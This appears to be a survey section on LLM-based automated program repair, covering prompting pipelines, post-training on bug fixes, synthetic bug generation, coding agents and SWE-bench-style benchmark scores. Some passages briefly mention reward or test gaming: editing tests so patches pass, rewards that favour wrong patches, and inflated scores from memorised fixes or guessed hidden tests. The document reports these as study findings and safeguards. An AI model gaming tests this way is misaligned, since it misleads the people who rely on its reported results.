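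*Hybrid Automated Program Repair by Combining Large Language Models and Program Analysis* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents GiantRepair, a tool that reuses model-written patches that have a useful structure but the wrong names. One bug in a Java library for JSON data needed a new `if` statement with the condition `!type.hasGenericTypes()`. The model wrote a new `if` with a method call as its condition, but it chose the wrong method. GiantRepair keeps the structure of such a patch and removes the names. It then tries variables and methods that exist at that point in the program and have the right types, and runs the tests on each result. This raised the number of correct fixes by an average of 28 percent on the older part of Defects4J and 23 percent on the newer part, without giving the models any additional information.

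### Showing only what caused the failure

CausalRepair selects the statements that affected a failure. It uses program slicing, which finds the statements that can influence a chosen statement. The tool first slices the failing test, keeping the check that failed and the lines it depends on. It then runs the shortened test, records every statement that executes and works backwards from the failure. It keeps a statement only if it supplied a value that the failure depended on or decided which branch the program took. Finally, it puts these statements back inside their classes and methods, with their comments and line numbers.

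One bug was in a Java class that stores text in an array and keeps the number of characters in use in a separate variable, `size`. The test deletes the word "three" and then searches for it. The search should return −1 for "not found", but it returned 6 because it ran to the end of the array, where the deleted letters were still stored. Given only the failing line, which showed a search with a wrong result, the model patched the loop. Given the slice, which also contained the deletion and the statement it triggered, `size -= len`, the model limited the search to the characters in use.

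*DebugRepair* (Wu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the values of variables from a failing run. If the model's first patch fails, the tool has it choose the variables that matter and insert print statements into the buggy function. To check that the model changed nothing else, the tool removes the print statements and comments from a copy and compares it with the original. If the model fails this check or a compilation check ten times, the tool inserts print statements by fixed rules. Either way, it runs the function on a sliced version of the failing test and adds the printed values to the conversation.

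DebugRepair fixed a loop that crashed by reading past the end of a text. The loop had a counter, `pt`, and a position, `pos`, which moved forward by the width of each character. Given only the error message, the model added a check that `pos` was within bounds. Printed values showed that at the start of the second pass `pt` was 1 and `pos` was already 2, the end of the text. With these values, the model saw that the lookup should have used `pt`, and its fix matched the developers'.

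The values that DebugRepair's print statements output follow from the code and the test, so a model that could trace the program perfectly would gain nothing from them. But they helped GPT-3.5. DebugRepair fixed 224 Defects4J bugs with that model, and 165 when the print statements were left out. Giving the model the whole test instead of the slice lowered the total from 224 to 164, possibly because irrelevant values made the useful ones harder to find.

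### Writing down the diagnosis first

*BRIEF* (Su, Zhao et al., 2026) has the model write a repair plan before an existing repair tool starts work. It collects the function's documentation comments, the failing tests with their output, and the surrounding code. The model uses these to state what the function is for, which rule the code breaks, what each failing test expects, where the change belongs, and whether to add, remove or modify code. The plan includes the type of change because models tend to add code even when the right fix is a deletion. The same model then checks the plan against the evidence in a separate call, without access to the reasoning that produced the plan. If the plan still fails this check after three rounds, the repair tool starts without one.

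In one case, a Java library for command-line options raised an error when the command line and a property setting selected different options from the same group. It should have kept the command line's choice and skipped the setting, and a comment in the buggy function described the missing check. RepairAgent, a coding agent, had the comment, the code and the failing test, but ran out of steps without fixing the bug. It succeeded when it had a plan that connected the three. In another case, the first draft of the plan cited a line of code that didn't exist and ignored one of two failing tests, and a check of the draft caught both errors.

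Su and colleagues measured each part of the design by running RepairAgent with GPT-6-Luna, a model from OpenAI, on all 835 usable Defects4J bugs.

| What RepairAgent received | Bugs fixed correctly | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual inputs | 59 | $0.143 |
| The collected evidence as well | 127 | $0.098 |
| The evidence rewritten as a plan | 216 | $0.059 |
| A plan that had passed the check | 256 | $0.057 |

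Adding the plan raised the number of fixed bugs from 127 to 216. The plan contains only information the model could find in the evidence, so the 89 additional fixes came from having the model interpret the evidence before editing. But when Su and colleagues left the failing tests out of the material for the plan, the full system fixed only 82 bugs, fewer than the 127 fixed with all the raw evidence and no plan.

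Plans that pass the check often still don't lead to a correct fix. GPT-6-Luna approved plans for 97 percent of the bugs, but only 31 percent of those bugs ended with a correct fix. DeepSeek-V3.2 approved plans for 29 percent, and 65 percent of those ended with a correct fix, possibly because it tended to approve plans only for easier bugs.

### Did the model already know the fix?

The CausalRepair experiments come closest to separating what the prompt supplied from what the model could already do. For each row below, Wu and colleagues changed one part of the pipeline and reran it on Defects4J with DeepSeek-V3.

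| Version | Bugs fixed correctly |
|---|---|
| Complete pipeline | 313 |
| Whole failing test instead of the slice | 282 |
| Only the failing line and its error | 193 |
| No slice of the program | 230 |
| No retries after a failed patch | 255 |
| No variants of passing patches | 260 |
| Plain model, up to 25 attempts | 157 |

Giving the model the whole test instead of just the failing line adds information and fixes 89 more bugs, which suggests that the model could not fix those bugs without knowing what the test does. Replacing the whole test with the slice fixes another 31. Because the slice mostly removes information, this gain suggests that the model already had what it needed and did better without the clutter, although the slice also includes helper code that the test calls. On this evidence, the prompt helped more by supplying information than by drawing out what the model already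 knew. The parts overlap, though, so the differences cannot simply be added up.

A prompt might also work by leading the model to reproduce a fix from its training data. Defects4J is old and public, so DeepSeek-V3's training data probably includes many of its fixes. Wu and colleagues therefore also used Defects4J-Trans, which contains 483 of the Defects4J bugs in code that other researchers had rewritten without changing what it does. They compared CausalRepair with the plain model and with ReinFix, a tool that searches the project for ingredients of a fix.

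| System | Original code | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 157 | 97 |
| ReinFix | 236 | 200 |
| CausalRepair | 313 | 289 |

When the code was rewritten, the plain model lost 38 percent of its fixes, ReinFix 15 percent and CausalRepair 8 percent. (Another table in the paper gives the plain model 146 fixes on the original code, which would make its loss 34 percent.) CausalRepair's lead over the plain model grew from 156 bugs to 192, which suggests that its slices did not work mainly by triggering memories of the original code. If they had, CausalRepair should have lost about as much as the plain model. A slice describes how the program behaves, which rewriting leaves unchanged, so the model depended less on recognizing the code.

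### Do the newest models still need this help?

Wu and colleagues ran DebugRepair with six models and compared each with the same model given a basic prompt. The table shows how many Defects4J bugs four of the models fixed correctly.

| Model | Basic prompt | DebugRepair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 124 | 195 | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 142 | 224 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 155 | 295 | 90% |
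| GPT-5.5 | 269 | 359 | 33% |

With a basic prompt, GPT-5.5, the newest of these models, fixed more bugs than GPT-3.5 did with the whole DebugRepair pipeline. GPT-5.5 still fixed 90 more bugs with DebugRepair than without it, but the experiment doesn't show which part helped, because the comparison changes several things at once, including the retries, the test slice, the printed values and the variants. Wu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time only with GPT-3.5. Since GPT-5.5 is much better at tracing code, the printed values may help it less than the other parts do.

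BRIEF's relative gains with GPT-6-Luna look more dramatic partly because the RepairAgent baseline is suspiciously weak. RepairAgent made 59 fixes, compared with 164 in its original evaluation with GPT-3.5 and 172 in the CausalRepair evaluation with DeepSeek-V3. The reason for the drop is unclear. ReinFix is a better guide because its baseline was closer to earlier results. With GPT-6-Luna, BRIEF raised ReinFix's correct fixes from 203 to 327, an increase of 61 percent. Su and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

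Su and colleagues also tried 41 Java bugs that date from after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2, so the model could not have seen the fixes. With that model, BRIEF raised the number of bugs RepairAgent fixed from 5 to 8 and the number ReinFix fixed from 13 to 16. They conclude that memorized fixes had little effect on their Defects4J results. Three extra bugs per tool is weak evidence for this, since the difference could come from chance. The relative gains were also much smaller than on Defects4J, at 60 percent instead of 209 for RepairAgent and 23 percent instead of 61 for ReinFix. Harder bugs may explain this, since 34 of the 41 need changes to several lines or files.

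All the pipelines tested on Defects4J start from a failing test, and most of their gains depend on it. On SWE-bench, where the tests are hidden, a system has to write its own failing test before it can use slicing, print debugging or test-based retries.

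## Does training on bug fixes add to what models know?

Post-training adjusts a model's parameters using further examples or rewards, whereas slices, printed values and repair plans change only the prompt. For program repair, the examples can be pairs of buggy and fixed code or records of successful agent runs, and the rewards usually come from tests.

### Pairs, runs and rewards

Training on pairs of buggy programs and their patches follows the same idea as SequenceR and CoCoNuT, but starts from a model already trained on a great deal of code. Given a buggy program v and the error log E from its failing tests, training raises the probability of the known patch Δ by maximizing the sum of log P(Δ | v, E) over the whole collection. A patch shows the result of the search for a bug but not the steps that led there, and in *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) got worse results from training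 on patches alone than from training on complete repair runs.

To train a model on runs, researchers have a strong model attempt many bugs as a coding agent and discard the runs that fail the tests. They then train a weaker model to predict each action in the remaining runs from what the agent had seen so far. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,438 real tasks from 11 Python projects. They trained Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0 to 20.6 percent.

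Reinforcement learning needs neither a stronger model nor a known patch. The model makes its own attempts, and hidden tests decide the reward. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, define the reward as

r = A × U × P,

where A is 1 if the patch applies to the code, U is 1 if the tests that the bug broke pass again, and P is 1 if the other tests still pass. Each is 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. In the version that Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, write out, an attempt's advantage is

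(reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the Django username bug, and hidden tests check both validator classes.

| Attempt | A | U | P | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the pattern in both classes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Corrects it in one class only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
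| Corrects both but stops allowing hyphens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Returns a malformed patch | 0 | – | – | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73. Training then makes the actions in that attempt more likely and the actions in the others less likely. Every action in an attempt shares the same advantage, so the second attempt is penalized as much as the fourth, although it found the right file and wrote the right pattern.

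If all four attempts at a task fail, or all four pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. When Liang and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 63 generated tasks four times each, it failed every attempt on 47 tasks and passed every attempt on 3, which left 13 tasks it could learn from.

A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 tasks at least once. Liang and colleagues briefly trained the weaker model on such successful runs, then retested it on five tasks it had always failed. It now solved three of them on some attempts but not others, and GRPO requires this mix of successes and failures. In the first full round of training, imitation followed by reinforcement learning raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public problems, from 28.5 to 30.2 percent. Imitation alone raised it to 29.1 percent, and reinforcement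 learning alone left it at 28.5. These gaps are not much larger than the variation between evaluation runs, which is about one point.

### A reward without tests

Running tests means installing every project, which is slow and often fails. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne et al., 2025) avoided this by rewarding similarity to the developers' patch. It gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 an issue and the full text of the relevant files. A malformed answer earned −1. Any other answer earned a score from 0 to 1 from Python's standard text comparison, which is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts.

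This reward can be higher for a wrong patch than for a correct one. In the toy class with the faulty `increment` method, the developer's line might be `return bar+1`, which has 12 characters. The wrong line `return bar+2` matches it in 11 characters and scores 22/24, or 0.92. The correct line `return 1+bar` matches in only 10 and scores 0.83.

Averaged over many tasks, the signal was still useful. The trained model solved 41.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified. That figure comes from generating 500 patches per problem and choosing one with the help of tests the model wrote, so it is not comparable with scores from a single attempt.

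### How to manufacture a bug

Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours setting up their 2,438 real tasks. It takes less labour to break a project whose tests pass and keep only the changes that make at least one test fail. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) used this method in *SWE-smith* to produce 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects, for $1,360 and about 20 hours of labour.

Yang and colleagues created bugs in several ways. In mutation, a program, not a language model, randomly edits a function's structure, for example by removing a condition or changing an operator. A language model can break a function on request, or it can rewrite the function from its name and description without being asked for a bug, and some of the new versions turn out wrong. A model can also be given an old fix to the project and rewrite the current files to undo it. They also combined several bugs from the same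 file or module into one task.

To compare the methods, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful runs from each and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Changes that broke a test | Cost per attempt | Median lines changed | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation | 40.2% | almost nothing | 5 | 8.6% |
| Model breaks the function on request | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 3 | 5.7% |
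| Model rewrites the function | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 24 | 8.8% |
| Model undoes a past fix | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 14 | 9.2% |

The margins of error are 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the only clear difference is that the deliberately broken functions were worse training material. Harder bugs weren't better training material. Models trained on four sets of increasing difficulty scored 12.4, 10.8, 13.6 and 12.2 percent.

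### How close do manufactured bugs come to real ones?

Pham and colleagues removed the body of a function or class, kept its signature and documentation, and had a model rewrite the body. When the model rewrote a class in pydantic, a Python library for checking data, one version left out the code that handles invalid input. Another called `b64encode` where the original called `encodebytes`, and the slightly different output made a test fail. A programmer who didn't know the library well could have made either mistake.

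Pham and colleagues showed 11 Python programmers a mixture of these synthetic bugs and real ones from GitHub. The programmers labelled 55 percent correctly, slightly better than guessing, and mistook more than half of the synthetic bugs for real ones. However, they saw short extracts with a model-written description of each bug, which may have hidden differences that would show up in a whole project.

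A more relevant test is how well a model repairs real bugs after training on each kind. Pham and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier problems. With 1,000 successful runs from each source for training, the model solved 11.7 percent after training on synthetic bugs and 11.3 percent after training on SWE-Gym's real ones, a difference of one problem. With all the available tasks, it solved 15.3 percent using synthetic bugs and 13 percent using real ones, a difference of seven problems, but the synthetic set contained almost four times as many bugs.

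In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), by contrast, a model trained on SWE-smith's synthetic bugs did slightly worse than one trained on the much smaller set of real tasks in SWE-Gym. Training on the project's own large collection of real tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 22.0 to 64.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified. On this evidence, a real bug is more useful for training than a synthetic one, though using more synthetic bugs can partly make up the difference.

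Accidental mistakes seem to make better training material than deliberate ones. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked agents to add features to a project and kept the cases where the agents broke existing tests by mistake. Training on 1,200 of these bugs gave results 2 percent better than training on 3,000 bugs from other collections. Accidental mistakes can also be harder to repair. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to repair programs with bugs from different sources, and gave it the test output. It fixed 68 percent of the bugs that people had planted, but only 45 percent of those that a small Qwen model had made while trying to solve the same tasks.

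### One model breaks the code and repairs it

A fixed collection of bugs gets easier as the model improves, but in self-play the model makes its own bugs, so the difficulty can rise with its skill. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave two jobs to a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model. In one job, it explores a working project, finds out how to run the tests, breaks the code and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. In the other, it gets the broken project and a description of the missing tests, and has to make them all pass. The researchers restore the original test files before scoring, so the model gains nothing by editing them, and delete the project's history so that it can't look up the original code.

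A successful repair earns +1 and a failed one −1. The reward for making a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- 1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeed and some fail
- −0.8 if all succeed or all fail
- −1 if the bug does not pass the validity checks

A bug fixed in a quarter of attempts gets a reward of 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55, while one fixed in half of attempts gets 0.10. This favours bugs that are hard but possible to fix, but rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well.

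Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The model also scored higher than a version trained on the same projects with human-written issues and tests. The instructions for making bugs mattered more than the reward. When Wei and colleagues asked only for a bug, the model ended up making trivial edits, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`. It learned more when they told it to remove large pieces of code or reverse old changes from the project's history.

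Choi and colleagues let their generator make any edit, and the bugs it produced became less realistic. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on single functions and tested it on 127 tasks with bugs from four sources. Its fix rate rose at first and later fell, mostly on bugs that people had written or edited. Tests can show that an edit breaks a program, but not whether a person would make that mistake. To correct this, they mixed 900 reference bugs into the repair training and rewarded the generator for edits that resembled them.

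| Source of the bugs | Plain self-play | With reference bugs |
|---|---|---|
| People planted them | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People edited a model's wrong answer | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Errors by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Errors by gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% |

The gain on bugs that people planted is fewer than two of the 127. The reference bugs also came from the same four sources as the test bugs, so part of the improvement comes from practice on the kinds of bug in the test.

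### Does training on code matter more than size?

*Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared four open models on bugs that need changes in one function. Each model got the buggy function and two example fixes, and wrote up to 200 patches. Meta made CodeLlama by training a small version of LLaMA 2, a general-purpose model, further on code. BugsCpp is a collection of real bugs in C and C++ projects.

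| Bugs fixed correctly | CodeLlama, 7 billion | LLaMA 2, 13 billion | StarCoder, 15.5 billion | DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J, older part (255) | 40 | 19 | 42 | 44 |
| Defects4J, newer part (228) | 34 | 18 | 44 | 50 |
| BugsCpp (106) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

CodeLlama fixed about twice as many Java bugs as LLaMA with roughly half the parameters. It also fixed nearly as many of the older bugs as DeepSeek-Coder, which is almost five times its size. Among the newer Defects4J bugs, CodeLlama fixed four that none of the other models did, and even LLaMA fixed one that the others missed. Sun and colleagues suggest using several models together. Some of these unique fixes may be luck, though, because a model that rarely finds a particular fix could easily miss it in 200 tries. CodeLlama found one of its fixes only on the 118th patch.

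The comparison suggests that training on more code gives a model knowledge it can use for repair. It provides little evidence about training on bug fixes, because CodeLlama's extra training was on code in general.

### New facts or a better procedure?

The projects in SWE-Gym and SWE-smith do not overlap with the 12 in SWE-bench, so training on them can't have taught a model how Django or Sphinx works. The agents that Lin and colleagues studied mostly lacked this kind of project knowledge. The training sets are also small. Pan and colleagues trained on 491 runs averaging about 19,000 tokens each, or roughly 9 million in all, yet the model's score almost tripled.

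Changes in the model's behaviour account for at least part of that gain. Before training, the model repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4 percent of the problems. Training cut the rate of such loops by 4.6 to 18.6 percentage points for most of the model sizes that Pan and colleagues tried. The trained models also returned fewer empty patches.

Yang and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on 5,016 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its score rose from 6.8 to 40.2 percent. More than a quarter of its runs still contained at least ten repeated commands in a row, compared with under 4 percent of Claude's. Runs with that much repetition failed 89 percent of the time. But changing the scaffold to stop the repetition didn't raise the score, so the loops were probably a symptom of failing to find the relevant code.

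Models can also pick up habits, including bad ones, from training. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the issue text for the training tasks included a failing test, so the expert model did not need to write one. A model trained on the expert model's runs tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 problems, compared with 379 for a model trained on ordinary issue text. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compared two versions of a 124-billion-parameter model trained on different collections of runs. The version whose training runs contained fewer actions and fewer repeated file reads also took fewer actions and reread files less often on new issues.

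Pham and colleagues' results for different model sizes fit the same explanation. The training runs came from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Model size | SWE-bench Lite before training | After training | Empty patches before | Empty patches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7% | 8.0% | 68.7% | 33.0% |
| 14 billion | 11.0% | 11.7% | 33.3% | 25.7% |
| 32 billion | 17.3% | 17.0% | 17.3% | 15.3% |

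The largest model did not improve when trained to imitate its own successful attempts, and much of the smallest model's gain may have come just from learning to submit a patch. But larger models can gain more than small ones, as they did in *SWE-Dev* (2025) when the number of training runs increased.

Reinforcement learning is an even clearer case, because a reward from tests shows only whether an attempt worked, not why. In both Choi's and Liang's experiments, the model also trained only on the tokens it wrote, not on the files it read. A model that improves this way is mostly learning to do more often what it could already do occasionally. It may still sometimes combine old knowledge in new ways. Liang and colleagues report 20 problems that the trained model solved and that neither the original model nor its teacher had solved. But they compared single runs, and agents solve somewhat different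 problems each time.

### Does the training carry over?

A better procedure should help with tasks other than repair, and sometimes it does. Wei and colleagues found that SWE-RL improved Llama on five kinds of task it had not trained on, including mathematics and predicting what code does. Supervised training on the same GitHub changes, mixed with other data, made Llama worse on these tasks on average. In *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a model trained on separate repair steps in a fixed pipeline before being adapted to work as an agent. Over three passes, it had produced 605 successful fixes by the end of the main editing stage, compared with 484 for a version without the pipeline training.

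Liang and colleagues measured repair on SWE-bench Pro and transfer on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks they kept out of training. The imitation run in the table used more than 6,500 SWE-smith tasks, while self-play started from 101 issues.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Imitation of a stronger model | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| Self-play | 29.1% | 13.1% |
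| Self-play with a stronger model's successful runs | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| The same, with tasks chosen to suit the model's current ability | 31.7% | 17.2% |

Imitation improved repair but not command-line work. Self-play improved both, though the gains from the plain version were close to the size of random variation. Starting from 1,000 issues instead of 101 and training for more rounds raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 32.0 to 33.3 percent but lowered the TerminalBench score from 17.5 to 16.1 percent. More practice at repair eventually seems to make a model more specialized. Other skills don't always transfer to repair either, since practice at tracing code did not improve repair in the earlier experiment with the Code World Model.

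Whether training on bug fixes in one programming language helps in another is harder to judge. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, training produced more new successes than new failures in Go, Python, TypeScript and JavaScript, but the training tasks covered all four. Sun and colleagues' models fixed an average of 15 percent of the Java bugs and 3.5 percent of those in C and C++. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to poor generalization across languages, but function length also played a part. All four models failed on a C++ bug that closely resembled one in Defects4J, but the C++ function had 166 lines and the Defects4J function had 51.

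Training can supply facts about a project when the project itself is in the training data. Yang and colleagues planted 1,276 bugs in a version of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, from just before 2022. They trained models on 700 successful runs at fixing planted bugs and tested them on 22 real SymPy bugs from later. A 32-billion-parameter model that had already had the general training went from fixing 33.3 percent of the real bugs to 42.4 percent, while its scores on other projects fell slightly. The gain is only about two bugs, but a 7-billion-parameter model improved by nearly as much when its 700 training runs all came from SymPy rather than from 100 different projects.

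## How do agents fix a reported bug in a real repository, and which bugs defeat them?

A coding agent that starts from an issue has to find the code, reproduce the failure and check its own patch. The Defects4J pipelines did much of this work before the model wrote anything. On the Django username bug, a good run by an agent might go like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
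| Search | searches the project for `UsernameValidator` | two classes in `validators.py`, and the code that uses them |
| Read | opens that file | two patterns, both ending in `$` |
| Reproduce | runs a script that gives `alice` plus a newline to both classes | no error, so both accept the bad name |
| Edit | replaces `$` with `\Z` in both patterns | confirmation that the file changed |
| Test | runs the script again, then the project's tests for user accounts | the script now raises an error, and the tests pass |
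| Submit | hands in the changed lines | nothing, since the run is over |

Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. In each turn the model writes a brief thought and one action, and the scaffold runs the action and returns its output. The model rereads the entire history before each turn, so long runs quickly get expensive. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n turns, or about 2.6 million for 50 turns. Most of those are tokens the model has already processed, which cost less than new ones.

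*SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a typical setup for running the benchmark of the same name. The model gets the issue, a token budget, a shell and two tools for editing files. Epoch AI instructs it not to change the tests, because a patch that renames a method and updates the tests to match would fail the project's own tests. The machine has no network connection, and Epoch AI deletes the project history from after the issue because it contains the human fix.

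The edit and test steps both matter a good deal. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025) measured them in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, using an agent that repairs failing tests at Meta. For the edit step, they gave the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the right file and detailed instructions for 210 fixes, and varied only the format of the answer. The model passed the tests on 30 percent of the tasks when it wrote a standard diff, which uses plus and minus signs and line numbers, and on 53 percent when it quoted the old code and wrote the new code beneath it. So on roughly a quarter of the tasks, the model could produce the change but not as a standard diff.

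For the test step, the whole agent ran on 123 real test failures. It repaired 28.5 percent with no feedback on its edits and 43.9 percent when it got the test results after each edit. Adding warnings from tools that check code without running it lowered the figure to 42.3 percent, or two fewer repairs. Runs with test results took about 12 turns instead of 7. When the agent made five separate attempts, at least one succeeded on 61 percent of the failures, a gain as large as the one from test results.

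### Bare loops and fixed pipelines

mini-SWE-agent, from the team behind the benchmark, gives the model a shell and little else. The team uses it for the "Bash Only" table on SWE-bench, which compares models and not the software around them. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, points out that such runs are useful because AI companies usually report their own scores.

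Agentless instead runs localization, repair and validation in a fixed order, and the model only answers the question it gets at each stage. Maddila and colleagues note that it outperformed the open-source agents of its time at a low cost. The table shows whether the program or the model makes each decision.

| Decision | mini-SWE-agent | Agentless |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | the model, by choosing its own searches | the model, which picks files, then functions, then lines |
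| When to stop looking | the model | the program |
| Whether to reproduce the bug | the model | the program, which asks for a test |
| How many patches to write | the model | the program |
| Which patch to submit | the model | the program, with the help of tests |

Both systems need a model that can recognize the faulty code and write the fix, but mini-SWE-agent also needs one that can manage an investigation. Weaker models do this badly and can get stuck in loops, as the Qwen model did before its SWE-Gym training. Agentless avoids this failure, but if its localization stage picks the wrong file, it cannot correct the mistake and patches that file.

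The two approaches also produce different patches. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared five systems' patches with the developers' fixes, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Among patches that passed the tests, 26 to 27 percent of those from Agentless and AutoCodeRover, which also works in set stages, matched the developers' code apart from details such as spacing. With OpenHands, where the model directs the work, 56 to 68 percent had a different structure from the developers' fix. The close matches could come from the pipelines' narrow focus on a few lines, or partly from the models' memory of the published fix.

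### Where the scores stand

Early systems solved few of these problems. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about 1.7 percent of SWE-bench when a search tool chose the files for it, and that SWE-agent, an early agent with commands designed for language models, raised this to 12.5 percent. On the cleaner SWE-bench Verified, the best systems passed 50 percent by late 2024. The top score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on that benchmark.

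Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That score is inflated. OpenAI had found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of 138 hard problems, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 84 percent, so Fable 5 must have passed most of them, either by guessing what the hidden tests checked for or by remembering the fix.

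SWE-bench Pro was supposed to replace it. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The tasks include new features as well as bugs, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines in about four files. Experts rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements, so the agent gets a better description than most bug reports provide. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3 percent of the public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score was 80.3 percent eight months later. It also estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

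The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* lists the scores from June 2026 as 80.3 percent for Claude Fable 5, 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, 58.6 for GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores depend heavily on who ran the test. In October 2026, Scale Labs' table had Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46.1 percent and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in first place with 61.5. GPT-5 now stands at 41.8 percent there, nearly twice its original score. Scale Labs capped some runs at 50 turns and a fixed cost, and gave others 250 turns and no cost limit. Much of GPT-5's gain may come from the looser limits, though the newer run also used a high reasoning setting. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes an attempt to avoid this problem by testing every model in one setup.

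Two newer benchmarks are designed to keep models from remembering the answers. DeepSWE has 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch for 91 open-source projects in five languages. According to Epoch AI, the makers never submitted the solutions to the projects, and a hand-written program checks each result by testing the software's behavior. SWE-rebench collects recent GitHub issues for each round.

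| Benchmark | Model | Solved | When | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | October 2026 | Scale Labs |
| DeepSWE | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| SWE-rebench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | February 2026 round | SWE-rebench |

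The DeepSWE figure, an average of five runs, comes from Anthropic's technical report on the model, by way of LLM Reference's *DeepSWE v1.1*. The SWE-rebench figure comes from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, which lists GPT-5.2 at 64.4 percent and the open model GLM-5 at 62.8 in the same round. That round had only 57 tasks, so a gap of 2.5 points is between one and two tasks. A month earlier, AI-Radar had reported 51.7 percent for Opus 4.6 on 48 tasks. The model was the same in both rounds, but the tasks and rules were different. AI Productivity explains that the February round replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on the length of the history and removed worked examples from the prompt.

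### Bugs that the report does not locate

The benchmarks above need an automatic grader, usually the tests that came with the fix. They therefore favour bugs that one program can reproduce on one machine, and leave out many that developers diagnose by reading logs.

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run on many machines and coordinate over a network. An agent gets the bug report, any logs or error traces, and the code from before the fix. It has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure, but not repair them. Three people independently used the developers' fix to mark the right blocks for each bug, then settled their differences. The median block is four lines long, and 46 percent of the bugs have more than one block.

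Coverage in the table is the share of the marked files or blocks that the agent named, and precision is the share of the blocks it named that were correct. Every agent ran on mini-SWE-agent and tried each bug three times. A bug counts as unstable if coverage of the marked blocks varied by more than 20 points between attempts.

| Model | File coverage | Block coverage | Block precision | Unstable bugs | Tokens per run |
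|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 14 | 130,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 19 | 149,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 23 | 474,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.2% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 33 | 2,784,000 |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 33 | 498,000 |

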